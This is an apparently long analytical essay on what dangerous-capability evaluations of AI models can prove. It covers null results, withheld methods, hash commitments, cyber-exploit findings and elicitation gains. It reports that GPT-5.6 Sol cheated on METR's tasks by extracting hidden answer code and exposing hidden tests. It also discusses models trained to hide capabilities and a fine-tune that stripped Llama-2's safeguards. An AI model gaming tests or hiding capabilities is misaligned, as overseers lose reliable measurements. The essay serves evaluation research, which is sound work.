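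Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general point about reports that put the probability of a catastrophe very low. The probability in such a report assumes that the report's argument is sound. Suppose the report gives a probability of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and in that case the probability of catastrophe would be one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues think a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is optimistic for scientific papers, judging by how often journals retract them.

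They add that a second, independent argument reduces this doubt but can't remove it. The same is true of tests. If a set-up has a 30% chance of being broken, 200 failed tasks in it still leave the reader with a 23% chance that the model has the capability. Splitting the tasks evenly between two such set-ups that break independently lowers that chance to 8.5%. Independence is hard to get, though, because two teams that have read the same papers and copied the same popular scaffold may both miss the method that would have worked.

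### How informative a clean result can be

Negative results can still be informative. Kaur (2026) argues this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* by calculating what Kaur calls the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. The paper is mainly about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. It compares two hypotheses about a model's harm rate, the share of test prompts that produce harmful output. One is that the rate is unacceptable, and the other is that it is half as high.

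Suppose the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and the testers use 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench test set. Finding no harmful outputs multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, while finding exactly one multiplies them by 1.54. A reader who starts at even odds moves to about 44% or 61%, so neither result changes the reader's estimate much. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, however, finding no harmful outputs on the same 520 prompts multiplies the odds by about 0.07, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs on that many prompts, so seeing none is surprising.

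Kaur correctly calculates that, with 520 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds more than a single harmful output does whenever the higher rate is above 0.133%. Above roughly 0.27%, as Kaur also notes, a single harmful output counts in the model's favour, because several would be expected at the higher rate. At 1%, for example, both results favour the safer model, the clean result more strongly. A clean result therefore outweighs contrary evidence from one harmful output only when the higher rate is between 0.133% and roughly 0.27%.

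Rare harms require far larger tests. Kaur calculates that a test needs 458 prompts to shift the odds by a factor of ten when the higher rate is 1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but they seldom are, because test builders often write many variations on a few templates. Kaur corrects for this with a standard method from survey statistics, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With four families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 40 tasks in the invented report would count as about 21 independent tasks.

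The developer could still have drawn a narrower conclusion from its score of zero on the 40 tasks. If the tasks were independent, it could have stated with 95% confidence that, with its elicitation, the model would solve fewer than about 7.2% of tasks of that kind. This claim is only about the test, but it follows from the score, whereas "the model lacks the capability" does not.

### Skill counts for more than volume

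The same calculation applies when skilled testers adapt their methods as they go. Kaur replaces the harm rates with the probabilities that the procedure elicits harm from a dangerous model and from an acceptable one, which play the roles of q and e respectively. A failure again multiplies the odds by (1 − q)/(1 − e). Kaur measures the result in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds.

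If a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure gives 3.17 bits of evidence against danger, dividing the odds of danger by nine. If each prompt on a fixed list had a success rate of 0.1% against dangerous models and 0.05% against acceptable ones, about 4,400 prompts would have to fail to give the same evidence. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together give only 2.92 bits. Kaur chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real procedure. A failure by the skilled team in the table above gives 3.3 bits, and a failure by the clumsy team gives half a bit.

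A campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends the model a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer. The shared-flaw problem applies here too, since an expert with a mistaken idea of how to approach the model may carry it through all hundred prompts. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning without the first expert's notes. Kaur considers miscounting trials in this way the most likely way for testers to exaggerate their evidence.

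A negative finding can be strong evidence only if q is high, and a reader can't work out q from the score. According to Kaur, measuring q requires a positive control, which means testing a model already known to have the capability, and laboratories almost never report the result of such a test.

### Incapability under any elicitation

Another claim in the same paper seems to support the slogan after all. Kaur asks whether a model can produce a harmful output "under any elicitation procedure". A reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds of capability by 1/ε, where ε is the false-positive probability. A null result multiplies them by about 1 "whatever n is", because a rare output is nearly as likely to be absent if the model is capable as if it isn't.

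Taken literally, this conflicts with the paper's own mathematics. Suppose a capable model has a one in 1,000 chance of producing the output on each attempt with the testers' procedure. The chance that the output never appears in 10,000 independent attempts is then less than one in 20,000. A null result after that many attempts would be excellent evidence of incapability, so the number of attempts, n, matters a great deal. For any fixed chance of success above zero, enough attempts will make a null result surprising.

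Kaur's claim holds if the rate could be zero. Someone's method might draw the output from a model that never produces it with the testers' method. This is the broken set-up in the shared-flaw formula, and it means the multiplier can't be lower than w. If the testers used one fixed list of prompts and "any elicitation procedure" includes everything anyone will ever think of, w and the multiplier may both be close to 1. If ten engineers spent two months on the testing and the question is what two programmers could achieve, w may be quite small. Kaur's view is therefore reasonable when the claim being tested is about the model itself, but too pessimistic when it is about a particular actor.

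The figure of 1/ε for a success holds only if the procedure almost always produces a positive finding on a capable model (q near 1), while the figure of 1 for a null result holds only if it almost never does (q near 0). The two figures therefore cannot describe the same procedure. They may belong to different stages, since finding a prompt that works can take a long search, while running it again to confirm the result is easy. With one procedure and one q, a success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by q/ε. This is still large if q is well above ε, but if a test gave a positive result for 1% of capable models and 1% of the others, a success would leave the odds unchanged.

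### How much evidence is enough

Whether to release a model depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Under Kaur's rule, the developer should release the model if the odds that it is dangerous are below 1/L, where L is how many times worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay unnecessarily. If a regulator sets L at 100 and starts from even odds, the test results have to multiply the odds of danger by less than 0.01 to justify release.

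A single failure by the skilled team multiplies the odds by 0.101, which is far from enough. Two independent failures multiply them by 0.0102, which is just short, and a third would be more than enough. If the evidence all comes from one set-up, the regulator has to believe that the chance of a shared flaw, w, is below 1%, because the multiplier cannot fall below w however many tasks are used. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about a set-up whose details the developer had withheld.

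Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to weigh a real inability claim this way in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, based partly on the model's failures in tests of stealth and of situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). The reviewers asked whether each set of failures was more likely if the corresponding inability claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use.

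They decided against publishing numerical ratios because the probabilities were highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but its output not directly useful. Likewise, the figures in this section show which unknowns matter most, but a regulator can't use them to conclude that the probability of danger is 28.8%.

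The review also shows that openly released tests can still be weak evidence. Google DeepMind had released its tests for anyone to inspect, and the reviewers praised it for that, but after inspecting the tests they concluded that the results supported the broad claim only weakly. If Google DeepMind had withheld its methods, the reviewers would have had more trouble judging how strong the evidence was.

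### Missing fossils and failed drug trials

Philosophers of science discuss much the same problem when they consider the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The usual reply is the Law of Likelihood, by which an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. Suppose palaeontologists look for a fossil intermediate between two living species and don't find one. If a shared ancestor would make finding one more likely, their failure counts against a shared ancestor, though only very slightly when fossils are rare. If the chance of finding an intermediate was only 1% given a shared ancestor, failing to find one multiplies the odds of a shared ancestor by no less than 0.99, whereas finding one might be enough to establish that the species share one.

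Some philosophers want a stricter standard, under which a failure is objective evidence only if the probabilities behind it are objective too. A reader who has guessed at q would then have a reason to lower her estimate but no objective evidence. That seems to describe her position fairly, though she still has to decide what to believe.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence counts as evidence only when researchers had good reason to expect to find something. He argues that geologists who study the distant past routinely appeal to absence, although they seldom had high expectations of finding anything. He thinks this is justified because it helps them investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions on which the main hypothesis depends. The Law of Likelihood can accommodate part of this, since it requires only that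 finding something be more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Brewer's idea applies well to a developer's own testers, because a score of zero gives them a reason to check whether the tools worked and the prompts suited the model. An outside reader can't check this if the developer has withheld the tools and prompts.

Drug regulators have had to write rules for this problem. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), international guidance that the US regulator, the FDA, adopted, uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A finding that one treatment works better than another itself demonstrates assay sensitivity. If a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have shown that it did. This is the same asymmetry as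 the one between premises 2 and 3.

Trials often fail to detect real effects. The FDA notes that in depression, anxiety and several other conditions, drugs that certainly work do not regularly beat a placebo, even in well-run trials. One remedy is to add a third group of patients, who take a drug known to work. If that drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial could evidently detect an effect, and the failure is more likely due to the new drug than to the trial.

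The FDA also points out in the guidance that a company hoping to show that its drug beats a placebo has a strong reason to run a careful trial, because most mistakes make a real difference harder to see. A company hoping to show that its drug is no worse than an existing one has a "much weaker stimulus" to avoid such mistakes, because they help its case. For example, two drugs look more alike when patients forget to take their pills.

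A developer testing for a dangerous capability is in the same position as this second company. It would like to see no effect, and a badly designed prompt or a tool that crashes will help it get that result. In one respect its incentives are worse. Some kinds of sloppiness, such as poor measurement, widen the margin of error in a drug trial, and a company whose margin is too wide can't show that its drug is no worse. Nothing similar stops a developer from reporting 0 of 40 and concluding that the model lacks the capability, however poor its measurements were.

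### What a reader may infer from the withholding

Such incentives can lower q even when the developer is honest. If a model unexpectedly solves a dangerous task, the developer will probably check the logs, rerun the test and look for a leaked answer, because a genuine success would be expensive. If the model scores zero, as everybody hoped, the developer has less reason to spend another month on the scaffold. A reader who knows that the developer gains from a negative result should therefore expect a somewhat lower q than she would from disinterested testers, even before considering what the developer has withheld.

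Withholding methods can also be evidence about the testers. A developer would presumably want people to know about a strong elicitation effort and not about a weak one. A reader could reasonably take silence as a sign of a weak effort if publishing had no drawbacks, but it can help attackers, and Barrett and colleagues accept that developers may have legitimate security or commercial reasons to restrict some details.

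How much a reader can infer from withheld methods depends on how often skilled testers would withhold theirs too. Suppose she starts out thinking that the skilled and clumsy teams are equally likely, and that the skilled team would withhold its methods half of the time and the clumsy team nine times in ten. Once she learns that the developer has withheld its methods, her probability that the team is clumsy rises to 64%. A failure to elicit the capability then leaves her with a 32.9% probability that the model has it, instead of 28.8%. If skilled teams would withhold their methods only one time in ten, those probabilities become 90% for a clumsy team and 39.3% for the capability. If every developer withholds everything as a matter of policy, withholding is no evidence of which team did the testing, and her probability that the model has the capability stays at 28.8%.

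A withheld exploit prompt therefore shouldn't be treated as an admission of poor work, since careful developers have a good reason to withhold one. That reason applies much less to the number of attempts, the hours the testers worked or the size of the computing budget. If a team really made 500 attempts at each task over eleven weeks, saying so would give an attacker almost nothing and make the developer considerably more credible. When a report leaves out even these figures, the reader has some reason to suspect that they were small.

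Withholding the method after a success is harder to read as a sign of weakness. A developer has little motive to invent a dangerous capability, because having one usually brings extra duties, although a company that sells security tools might welcome the publicity. It also matters little if the reader misjudges the developer's testers, because even the clumsy team's successes left her more than 96% confident that the model had the capability.

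## When a positive finding can stand without its method

The clumsy team's successes were convincing only because its false-positive rate was 1%. A reader who hasn't seen a team's method needs another reason to believe that its false positives are that rare. The best reason is that other people can check what the model produced, as the headteacher can check the school's timetable.

Barnett and Thiergart treat any completed task as proof that the model has the capability. How far a reader can accept this in dangerous-capability tests depends on who can check the output and how much the developer claims beyond what the output shows.

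### Outputs that other people can check

Many flaws in software are easy for outsiders to check. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skill, and gave it only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, and wrote an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take full control of a server. The FreeBSD flaw is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so outsiders can confirm that it exists without seeing Anthropic's prompts.

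Carlini and colleagues could check most of these flaws automatically with Address Sanitizer, a tool that raises an alarm when a running program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A model can't set off that alarm as easily as it can write a convincing report of a bug that doesn't exist. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, and all of them were real. The check doesn't work for logic bugs, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password, because the program still runs normally, so somebody has to judge whether it is doing what its designers intended.

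People outside Anthropic have also checked many of the findings. Anthropic (2026) reports on a public dashboard that its models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by 2 November. Six security firms working with the company had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because the more serious findings get priority for review. The confirmed findings also include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had fixed 629 that it knew of. Even if only those 629 were real, they would be ample evidence that the models can find vulnerabilities.

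In this case Anthropic described its method and withheld most of the output. The main prompt amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". The details of the vulnerabilities were dangerous because more than 99% of them were still unfixed. Withholding the output is a bigger problem for readers than withholding the prompt, because the output is what they would check. Everyone except the maintainers, who could check it immediately, had to wait.

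### What a cryptographic commitment proves

Anthropic published hashes of its undisclosed reports and exploits so that the public can check the files against them once they are released. It used SHA-3, a hash function that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma in the file produces a very different string. Nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make two files with the same string. For the 224-bit version that Anthropic used, finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹¹² attempts.

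A company can therefore publish the string, called a commitment, in April and the file in August. Anyone can then put the file through the same function and check whether the result matches the published string. Anthropic published 15 commitments with its April article and promised to release the corresponding documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the people responsible for the software.

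Until the company releases the files, a commitment proves very little. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files "could be empty". The company risks its reputation, since people will notice if it never releases them, but readers have learned nothing about the model.

Once the file is published, readers know that it existed on the day the commitment appeared. If it contains a working exploit for a flaw that nobody else knew about in April, somebody at Anthropic had that exploit in April. The commitment doesn't show how many attempts had failed. It also doesn't show whether the model wrote the exploit or how much people helped, because the hash would be equally valid if a human expert had written all of it.

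A company can also mislead by choosing which commitments to reveal. A fortune-teller could seal 32 envelopes covering every possible set of winners in five tennis matches, then open only the correct one. To prevent this, the company has to list all its commitments and account for each. Anthropic's dashboard lists 7,349, including withdrawn ones, which are marked as such. However, the date beside each commitment comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date when the hash became public.

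### Poisons that existed only as predictions

A commitment works if people will eventually be able to check the output safely, but to check a new chemical weapon, they would have to make it first.

At a conference in 2021, a speaker described how his company had used drug-discovery algorithms to look for nerve agents. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* reports that the algorithms, which used public data, proposed thousands of molecules similar to the nerve agent VX and predicted that they would be more toxic than VX. They also proposed VX itself. Urbina and colleagues published the work in 2022 without the structures of the new molecules.

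Because VX was already known to be lethal, its appearance showed that the search had reached at least one real poison. Readers could reasonably conclude that a drug-discovery program can be turned into one that looks for poisons, but not that the company had discovered thousands of new nerve agents. The toxicity of the new molecules had only been predicted, and readers could not tell how many were really toxic or how many a chemist could make. Publishing the structures would have let chemists assess some of this, but it would also have given an attacker a list to start from.

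### How a success can mislead

A model may succeed because it remembers the answer. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, in a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs. This is one reason they had it search for new flaws, which it could not have memorised. Outsiders can check that a flaw is new, but a reader can't tell from a score of 85% on a set of questions whether the answers were in the training data. Remembered answers also matter less for security, since an attacker could often find the same walkthrough.

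Human help is harder to detect, because an exploit runs the same way whoever wrote it. Carlini and colleagues state that nobody helped with the FreeBSD exploit after the first request. For some web browsers, the model found and combined the weaknesses by itself, then worked with Anthropic's staff to make the attack more severe. A reader could not see this difference in the finished exploits. The number of findings helps a little, since it is hard to believe that human experts secretly found 6,009 real flaws in a year. For any single exploit, though, readers must either check the logs or take it on trust that the model worked autonomously.

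The test may also be easier than it sounds. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for a part of Firefox 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. According to another footnote, the testers used a stand-in for the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. The result is good evidence that the newer model is better at this work, but it doesn't show that those exploits would take over an ordinary user's computer.

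A developer may also describe a greater capability than its model has shown. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. Finding a flaw is only the first step. Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any into a working remote attack. It did write working exploits that required the attacker to already have an account on the machine.

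### Counting a success obtained by cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

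METR detected more cheating in the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, its submission included code that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to mark it.

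Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a day-long task, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts the cheats as failures, 57% if it discards them, and 70% if it counts them as successes. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so this choice can change it substantially.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
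|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the longest tasks. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours the model would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. A figure of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

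A reader who saw only one of these figures could not work out the others. This is a problem for premise 2, that a success shows the capability no matter which method the testers used. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the elicitation may produce false successes.

A model that cheats by extracting hidden source code from a test environment has still shown that it can get past a barrier, even if it can't do the programming task. Someone worried about hacking might learn more from its attempts to cheat than from its honest ones.

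### One success and a success rate

The OpenBSD flaw was the most serious one Mythos Preview found in a thousand runs on that system. The run that found it cost under $50, but all thousand cost nearly $20,000. Carlini and colleagues give both figures and point out that the lower one makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40, the cost averaged around $500 per finding.

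For the Linux examples in the same article, Carlini and colleagues gave the model 100 known flaws. The model picked 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote a working exploit for more than half of those. Carlini and colleagues then described the two that they thought best demonstrated its abilities. This selection is legitimate, and they explain each step, but a reader could not judge from two such examples alone how the model usually performs.

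Selection does more damage when the check is unreliable. If a marker wrongly passes a failed attempt with probability e, the chance of at least one false success in k independent attempts by a model that can't do the task is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If e is 1%, the chance of at least one false success is 63% after 100 attempts. After 1,000 attempts it is almost certain, and the testers should expect about ten false successes. A perfect check rules out false successes however many attempts are made, but a report that mentions only the best attempt will still make the model look more reliable than it is.

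The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview. The model completed a simulated attack on a network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. This shows that the model can complete the attack, but gives only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. Three successes in ten independent attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

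A published count may not give a rate. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report that Claude 2, an early model, gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but counted prompts rather than responses. The rate of harmful responses could therefore be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts drew one, to 1.2%, if all five responses to each were harmful. The report doesn't give this rate, which matters to users because they receive one response at a time.

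### Whether the model helped

To claim that a model helps attackers, a developer has to compare what they achieve with it to what they would achieve without it. Suppose 12 of 20 novices produce a workable plan while using a model. They might all have failed without it, or just as many might have succeeded with a search engine. Publishing every prompt would not show which is true. The testers need a control group of similar people who attempt the same task without the model.

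For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists and find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants used two versions of Llama-2-70B, a model whose weights Meta had published. One was Meta's own version, and the other, called "Spicy", had been fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. Participants could also search the web. Meta's version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while Spicy nearly always tried to answer. After one to three hours, nobody had all the information they needed, though one participant came very close.

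This comparison supports the claim that removing the model's safeguards, which took about $200 of fine-tuning, makes it answer. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the study can't show how much either version added to a web search. Gopal and colleagues themselves say that public sources contain enough information to map out several routes to the virus. Critics soon pointed out the missing group, and one of the researchers replied that the paper was mainly about future models, but agreed that a controlled study could help settle the question for current ones. Hong and colleagues later included an internet-only group in their laboratory trial. In *Public Weights?*, jefftk (2023), a colleague of some of the researchers at SecureBio, liked several things about the paper but thought its message was unsettled.

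When participants missed a key piece of information, the researchers, who already knew what to ask, also put the question to Spicy themselves, and it could supply the answer every time. They found that Spicy could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, which most novices couldn't. The researchers' results are therefore a poor guide to what a novice would get from the model.

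Gopal and colleagues withheld the key information on their scoring checklist, for obvious reasons. So readers can't judge how close "very close" was, but even with the full checklist they wouldn't know how well the participants would have done without a model.

### Which claims survive

Suppose the developer in the invented report had announced that its model solved 3 of the 40 tasks, each time by breaking into a test network, but had withheld its prompts, tools and scaffold. If an independent owner of those networks confirms the break-ins, a reader can be nearly certain that they happened. If the owner has also seen logs showing that the model carried them out, the reader can be nearly as certain that the model, with that scaffold, has the capability. That may be enough for a regulator to require stronger safeguards.

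The reader needs more information before she can accept further claims. To believe that the model works cheaply, she needs the cost of all the attempts, including the failed ones. To believe that the model gives attackers an advantage over what they could already do, she needs a comparison with people who don't have it. The developer could publish most of this without revealing any prompts.

She also has to be careful about what she concludes from the score. The developer's decision to withhold the method does little to weaken the claim that the model can solve at least 3 of the 40 tasks. But the claim that it can solve only 3 is a negative finding about the other 37, and better testers might have gotten the model to solve some of those.

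## How much results change when elicitation improves

How far a reader should discount a score of zero depends partly on how much scores usually change when elicitation improves. Several teams have measured this by testing the same model in two ways or by repeating another team's test with more effort. The best-known examples are from 2024 and 2025 and involve models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

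### GPT-4 Turbo and Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests in which a language model has to find and exploit memory errors in small programs. In the buffer-overflow tests, the model must supply an input that overruns the memory reserved for that input, so that the program prints a score that normal use cannot produce. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. The other models also did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that such models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

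Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown software flaws, thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. The model received the program's source code and had to reply with only the answer, without writing out its reasoning or testing any inputs. They built a scaffold called Naptime that let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. They then ran the buffer-overflow tests with Meta's original prompt and with Naptime, and recorded the result of a single attempt and the best result of twenty.

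| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 with ten Naptime attempts, so later accounts describe a rise from 5% to 100%. Those two figures differ in both the scaffold and the number of attempts. Most of the gain came from the scaffold, since GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 with twenty attempts using Meta's prompt but 0.71 with a single attempt using Naptime.

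Naptime barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. Gemini 1.5 Flash also did poorly until Glazunov and Brand noticed that neither prompt told the model to look for a vulnerability. When they added one sentence telling it to find and exploit one, Flash's score with Naptime rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Flash's result is a more worrying precedent for the invented report than GPT-4 Turbo's, because Flash had scored close to zero in twenty attempts with Meta's prompt.

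In a second group of tests, the model had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 with twenty Naptime attempts. (The starting score of 0.24 in the summary at the top of Glazunov and Brand's post is not GPT-4 Turbo's.) Much of this gain had little to do with the scaffold. Adding Address Sanitizer, which detects memory errors, doubled the score for a single attempt from 0.16 to 0.32 with the prompt unchanged, and one Naptime attempt reached only 0.36. Some of the programs also had an easy, unintended way to crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. On the corrected tests, a single attempt by Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with Naptime (0.22) than with the plain prompt and Address Sanitizer (0.27).

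Better elicitation did not make GPT-4 Turbo dangerous. Glazunov and Brand wrote that such tools still needed substantial progress before they would matter to professional security researchers. Each test program contains a flaw and the model is told how the program will receive input, whereas much of the skill in real work is finding where to look. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, agrees that the model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but calls Meta's reasoning "totally wrong". Meta may well have been right about what attackers could do with 2024 models, but its scores were poor evidence for that conclusion, because a model that scored 0.05 could have scored 0.71 with better elicitation.

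### Two discrepancies from 2025

Stein-Perlman gives two further examples, both from tests of whether models can do AI research. The first uses RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. On part of it, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for the model commonly known as Claude 3.6 Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the same part. The gap between the two teams' scores for Claude 3.6 Sonnet was therefore ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

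According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Anthropic concluded from its tests as a whole that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software engineering tasks that take people two to eight hours, but the company did not interpret the RE-Bench scores. Anthropic also cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but accepts that there may have been a good reason for the difference. The 0.30 is therefore a difference between two set-ups, and nobody has shown how much of it came from elicitation.

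In the other example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research and development, and later recalculated it as about 0.72. The model had one attempt at each task for the first score and several for the second. More attempts can produce a change of this size without any new skill. If each independent attempt had a 0.15 chance of success, eight attempts would have raised the chance of at least one success to 73%.

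If users can easily recognise a good result, the best of several attempts is the more informative figure. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts, reasoning that if a model passes a task 10% of the time, somebody can probably improve it to pass much more often. If users can't tell good results from bad ones, 0.72 exaggerates what they would get.

### Surveys and experiments before 2026

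To compare such gains, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed published improvements in tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers and generating training data. They estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to match each gain. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than five times as much training compute, and some to more than twenty times. Where a technique required fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey relied on published results, and researchers seldom publish techniques that had no effect, so its figures probably overstate the typical gain.

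METR's *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024) compared versions of GPT-4 on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its performance about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 had. METR's work on scaffolds added a smaller gain that may have been due to chance.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation techniques on models trained, like Greenblatt and Roger's, to hide capabilities. Prompting recovered the hidden capabilities on multiple-choice questions, while steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered them from the models with the more robust lock. A tester who used only prompts might therefore have found the capabilities on the multiple-choice questions but wrongly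 concluded that these models couldn't write the code.

### What a larger budget adds

Much of the recent evidence concerns the computing budget, which testers usually count in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Until late 2025, a bigger budget seldom changed the results of cyber tests, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that newer models can benefit from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers normally allow. AISI and the security firm Irregular each ran private cyber tasks on older and newer models with unusually large budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

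An attacker could easily afford this. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. The two hypothetical programmers with $50,000 could buy about 5,000 runs at the average price. But each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the gains come slowly. AISI warns that it had too few runs to measure success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

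AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later study of more kinds of task, estimated time horizons for cyber tasks at a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. AISI had previously used the smaller budget to estimate that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so testing with the smaller one underestimated both the models' ability and their rate of progress.

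Testers can have good reasons for a tight token limit. AISI explains that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models would solve so many of its tasks that it couldn't calculate a horizon. The limit and AISI's simple scaffold understate what the models can do, but AISI accepts this because they let it compare models. A developer claiming that a model lacks a capability can't accept such an understatement, because it needs the model's best performance.

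AISI recommends plotting the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound. The plot is less informative when the scores are all zero. On a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model that AISI tested succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who counted only complete attacks and tried budgets of 1, 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would have drawn a flat line at zero, the same result as for a model that can't do the task. Counting completed steps would at least show whether the model was getting closer.

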